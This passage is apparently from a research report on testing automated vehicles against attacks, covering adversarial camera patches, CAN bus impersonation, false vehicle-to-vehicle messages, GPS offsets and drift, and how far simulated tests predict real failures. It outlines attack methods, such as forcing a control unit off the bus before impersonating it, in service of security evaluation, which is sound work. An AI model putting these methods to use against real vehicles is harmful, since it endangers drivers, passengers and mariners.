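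A patch's appearance changes before it reaches the vision model. The printer alters its colours, sunlight or shade changes its contrast, the lens and camera software blur or sharpen its edges, and distance removes detail. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1-centimetre detail is four pixels wide at 5 metres but less than one pixel wide at 30 metres, where the camera blends it with its surroundings. A simulator that draws the pattern too sharply gives the model details that a real camera would not record.

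On a CAN bus, message priority affects whether a false message arrives before or after the genuine one. A control unit also disconnects itself from the bus if too many of its transmissions fail, so an attacker can try to provoke such errors to silence the unit before impersonating it. Researchers who simulate the attack by editing a recording have to assume that this step worked. A test bench such as FAV-NSS can reproduce more of the timing than an edited recording can.

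### An hour of traffic with false messages

Gaber and colleagues built a closed-loop framework for studying false messages between vehicles by extending VaN3Twin, a platform that combines traffic and wireless network simulators. The messages report each vehicle's position, speed and heading.

Its library contains 76 attacks in nine groups. Some falsify a car's position, speed, acceleration, heading or size. Others replay old messages, flood the network, create fake vehicles or falsely report emergency braking. The simulated network delivers the messages, and software in the receiving cars decides whether to change speed. The traffic simulator then moves the cars, which report their new movement in their next messages.

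The researchers simulated the same hour of traffic eleven times: once without an attack, once with each group of attacks and once with all nine groups together. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 374 were attackers and 150 others could react to messages. The framework recorded both how each car moved and what that car reported, so the researchers could trace a collision back to a particular message. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later.

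| Simulated hour | Collisions | Collisions involving a car acting on a false message |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66 | 0 |
| False speeds | 105 | 17 |
| Invented vehicles and false identities | 76 | 7 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| All nine groups together | 66 | 7 |

Only the increase for false speeds is clearly larger than chance would explain. If collisions happened independently, two simulated hours with the same underlying risk would typically differ by about 11 collisions. The other nine attack runs had between 60 and 76 collisions, within 10 of the run without an attack. Near-collisions increased in some runs even when collisions did not, for example from 794 to 861 when cars reported false dimensions, but that increase is not much larger than chance could produce.

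The case of indirect influence is more informative than these totals. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Car A accepted the message and began to move, then accurately reported its own movement. Car B received A's message about a second after the attacker had sent the false one, and it also began to move. The message that moved B was unaltered and correct, so even a perfect detector of false messages would not have rejected it. Editing recorded messages could not have revealed this effect.

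The same thing could happen at sea if one ship turned to avoid a fake vessel and a nearby ship then turned in response to the first ship's genuine AIS reports. None of the ship studies described earlier tested this.

Several choices make the collision counts a poor guide to real roads. The researchers used one road network and fixed the random seeds, which are the starting values for the simulator's random choices. They switched off message security, so the results best represent attackers with valid credentials, who could still send false information. They also disabled the traffic simulator's safe-speed check while a car was following commands from its message software, which may help explain the 66 collisions in an hour without any attack.

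### How much a series of passes proves

A vehicle that passes every run may still fail sometimes. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the probability that all $n$ runs pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

| Runs, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
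|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to each pairing of patch and car in the rooftop tests of production cars. An attack that failed three times in those tests might still work more than half the time. The drift test specified earlier had 30 runs for each of six combinations of speed and direction. If the car passed them all, its failure rate for any one combination could still be almost 10%. The 180 attacked runs together would limit the average failure rate across the six combinations to about 1.7%, but the rate for one combination could be much higher.

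The runs also have to be independent. If a tester runs a deterministic simulator 300 times with the same settings and random seed, every run will be identical. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to vary the noise, traffic and timing. Even then, the limit applies only to the simulated vehicle. As Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out, more runs reduce sampling error but don't correct an error in the model.

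A larger problem is that an attacker doesn't choose conditions at random. Let $w_i$ be the share of test runs under condition $i$, and $p_i$ the failure rate under that condition. Random testing measures the average failure rate, while an attacker who can recognise the worst condition and wait for it faces the highest:

$$p_{\text{average}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad p_{\text{attacker}} = \max_i p_i$$

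Suppose an attack always works when a car accelerates out of a bend while its lidar is performing badly, and that this happens in 0.5% of test runs. The average failure rate is then 0.5%, which is within a limit of 1%, and there is a 22% chance that 300 random runs include no such moment. But an attacker who waits for one succeeds every time. FusionRipper succeeded far more often than random offsets did, which shows that the gap between the average failure rate and an attacker's success rate can be large in practice.

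Adding more random runs makes it more likely that testers will catch a rare combination, but it takes a lot of computing time. To have a 95% chance of including a combination that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs. Each simulated hour in the VaN3Twin study took three to four hours to compute. At that rate, 30,000 one-hour runs would take one computer more than a decade.

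### Searching for failures automatically

In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos used an algorithm to search for the worst conditions for a simulated military convoy, in which a vehicle running autonomous driving software follows a leader. The attacks blocked the follower's GPS data, shifted the GPS position by a fixed amount or made it drift. The algorithm could change the driving scenario and the start, duration and size of the attack.

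Hickey and Vlahopoulos used a genetic algorithm, which treats each test as a list of numbers. The algorithm runs a varied set of tests, scores the results, then combines and slightly alters the better tests to make the next set. Tests scored higher if they made the vehicle stray further from its path, drive too fast or move more jerkily than in a run without an attack. The method also rewarded variety, because the search could otherwise keep producing near-copies of the first serious failure.

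In the final set of tests, position offsets as small as 1.1 metres, combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, caused failures. The failures included leaving the path, falling too far behind the leader and running out of time. The search found many more conditions that caused failures than random changes to the data did. A scripted test with a few fixed offsets could easily miss these conditions, because a small offset may do harm only if it begins at the wrong moment and lasts long enough. A drift of 0.1 metres per second adds a metre every ten seconds.

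A search of this kind deliberately concentrates on bad conditions, so if 40% of its tests fail, that figure doesn't measure how often the vehicle would fail on an ordinary day. The search may also find failures caused by errors in the simulator. For example, if the simulated tyres have too little grip, it may find many failures that real tyres would prevent. Hickey and Vlahopoulos note that the drift failures resembled behaviour observed in tests with GPS position errors, which makes simulator error a less likely explanation for those failures. A tester would still need to repeat the worst cases on better equipment or a real vehicle.

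### The same test in simulation and on a real car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matched tests with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. The experiment directly measured whether a simulator produces correct test results, although it did not include an attacker. The car used either an end-to-end system that steered directly from camera images or a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

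The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane. The harder course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

| System and course | Real car and sensors | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
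| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation matched the real failure count in only three of the six rows. It predicted too many failures for the end-to-end system on the harder course and too few for the same system in the unfamiliar room. An engineer therefore couldn't correct the results by assuming that the simulator always erred in the same direction.

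Some of these differences are more certain than others. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, a split of five failures to none would occur less than 1% of the time, four to none in eight runs each about 8% of the time, and three to none in three runs each about 10%. But a further experiment supports the result for the modular system. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. Its earlier failures therefore came from errors in detecting the obstacles, a task the simulated sensor had made too easy.

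The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, travelling 30% further with the same throttle commands. Its turning circle was 14% too small to the right and 45% too small to the left, possibly because the simulator had been tuned on right turns. Using the real car with simulated sensors nearly eliminated these errors, but the end-to-end system still failed every run on the harder course, so the differences in sensor data mattered more than the differences in motion.

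This is a reason for caution about patch tests, which depend on fine details of the camera image. The few comparisons for patches also gave mixed results. One detector accepted Ma and colleagues' false stop sign far less often in digital images than outdoors, but the small printed version of the dirty road patch changed the steering about as much as intended.

There is much less evidence for the other attacks, because researchers have checked the realism of simulated satellite reception and network traffic far less often than that of simulated camera images. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 56 examined camera perception. Seven examined how the car estimates its own position, none as the main aspect of the gap, and only three examined communication between or within vehicles. The survey covers peer-reviewed work on road vehicles since 2018, so it leaves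 out industrial tests and ships.

### When a simulated result is credible

Researchers should state exactly which claim a simulated attack supports, because a simulator that is good enough for one claim can be useless for another. For example, overwriting the position value tests how the car responds to a false position, but not whether an attacker could produce one.

The next requirement is a set of matched runs, in which the same software faces the same situation in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for researchers to publish all four combinations of passing and failing. An overall rate of agreement can hide the important errors, as these invented results from 100 matched runs show:

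| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 80 | 8 |
| Failed in simulation | 2 | 10 |

The simulator classified 90% of the runs correctly but missed 8 of the 18 real failures (44%), which is far too many for a safety test.

The matched runs should include the attack, because attacks put the vehicle in situations that are rare in ordinary driving. For satellite spoofing, a laboratory could play recorded signals into a real receiver through a cable and compare the position and uncertainty it reports with the simulated values. Comparing two simulators cannot replace tests on real hardware, because both may contain the same mistake.

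Matched runs also show how large the simulator's error is, and the pass limit should allow for it. In the drift test, the car had to stay within 0.5 metres of the lane centre. If simulated and real cars differ by up to 0.1 metres in matched runs, the simulated car should have to stay within 0.4 metres. That allowance applies only to conditions like those in the matched runs. With the small-scale car, for example, an engineer who had checked the simulator only on right turns would have badly underestimated its error on left turns.

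UNECE has guidelines for assessing simulation tools, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues say researchers still have to turn such guidelines into measurable limits for specific claims. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 188 reported no public code, data or other material, which leaves outsiders little to check.

Physical trials also cover few conditions. Showing with statistical confidence that automated cars cause no more deaths than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, even without an attacker. The rooftop tests were run on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, and the Plymouth team tested a small number of boats. The 2024 ship trial with virtual traffic took place on an almost flat sea, where radar can detect small boats most easily, so it could not have shown how a system that compares AIS with radar performs when waves hide a real boat's echo. A simulator could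 vary the waves thousands of times, but only measurements in rough water would show whether the simulated radar misses the same boats as a real one.
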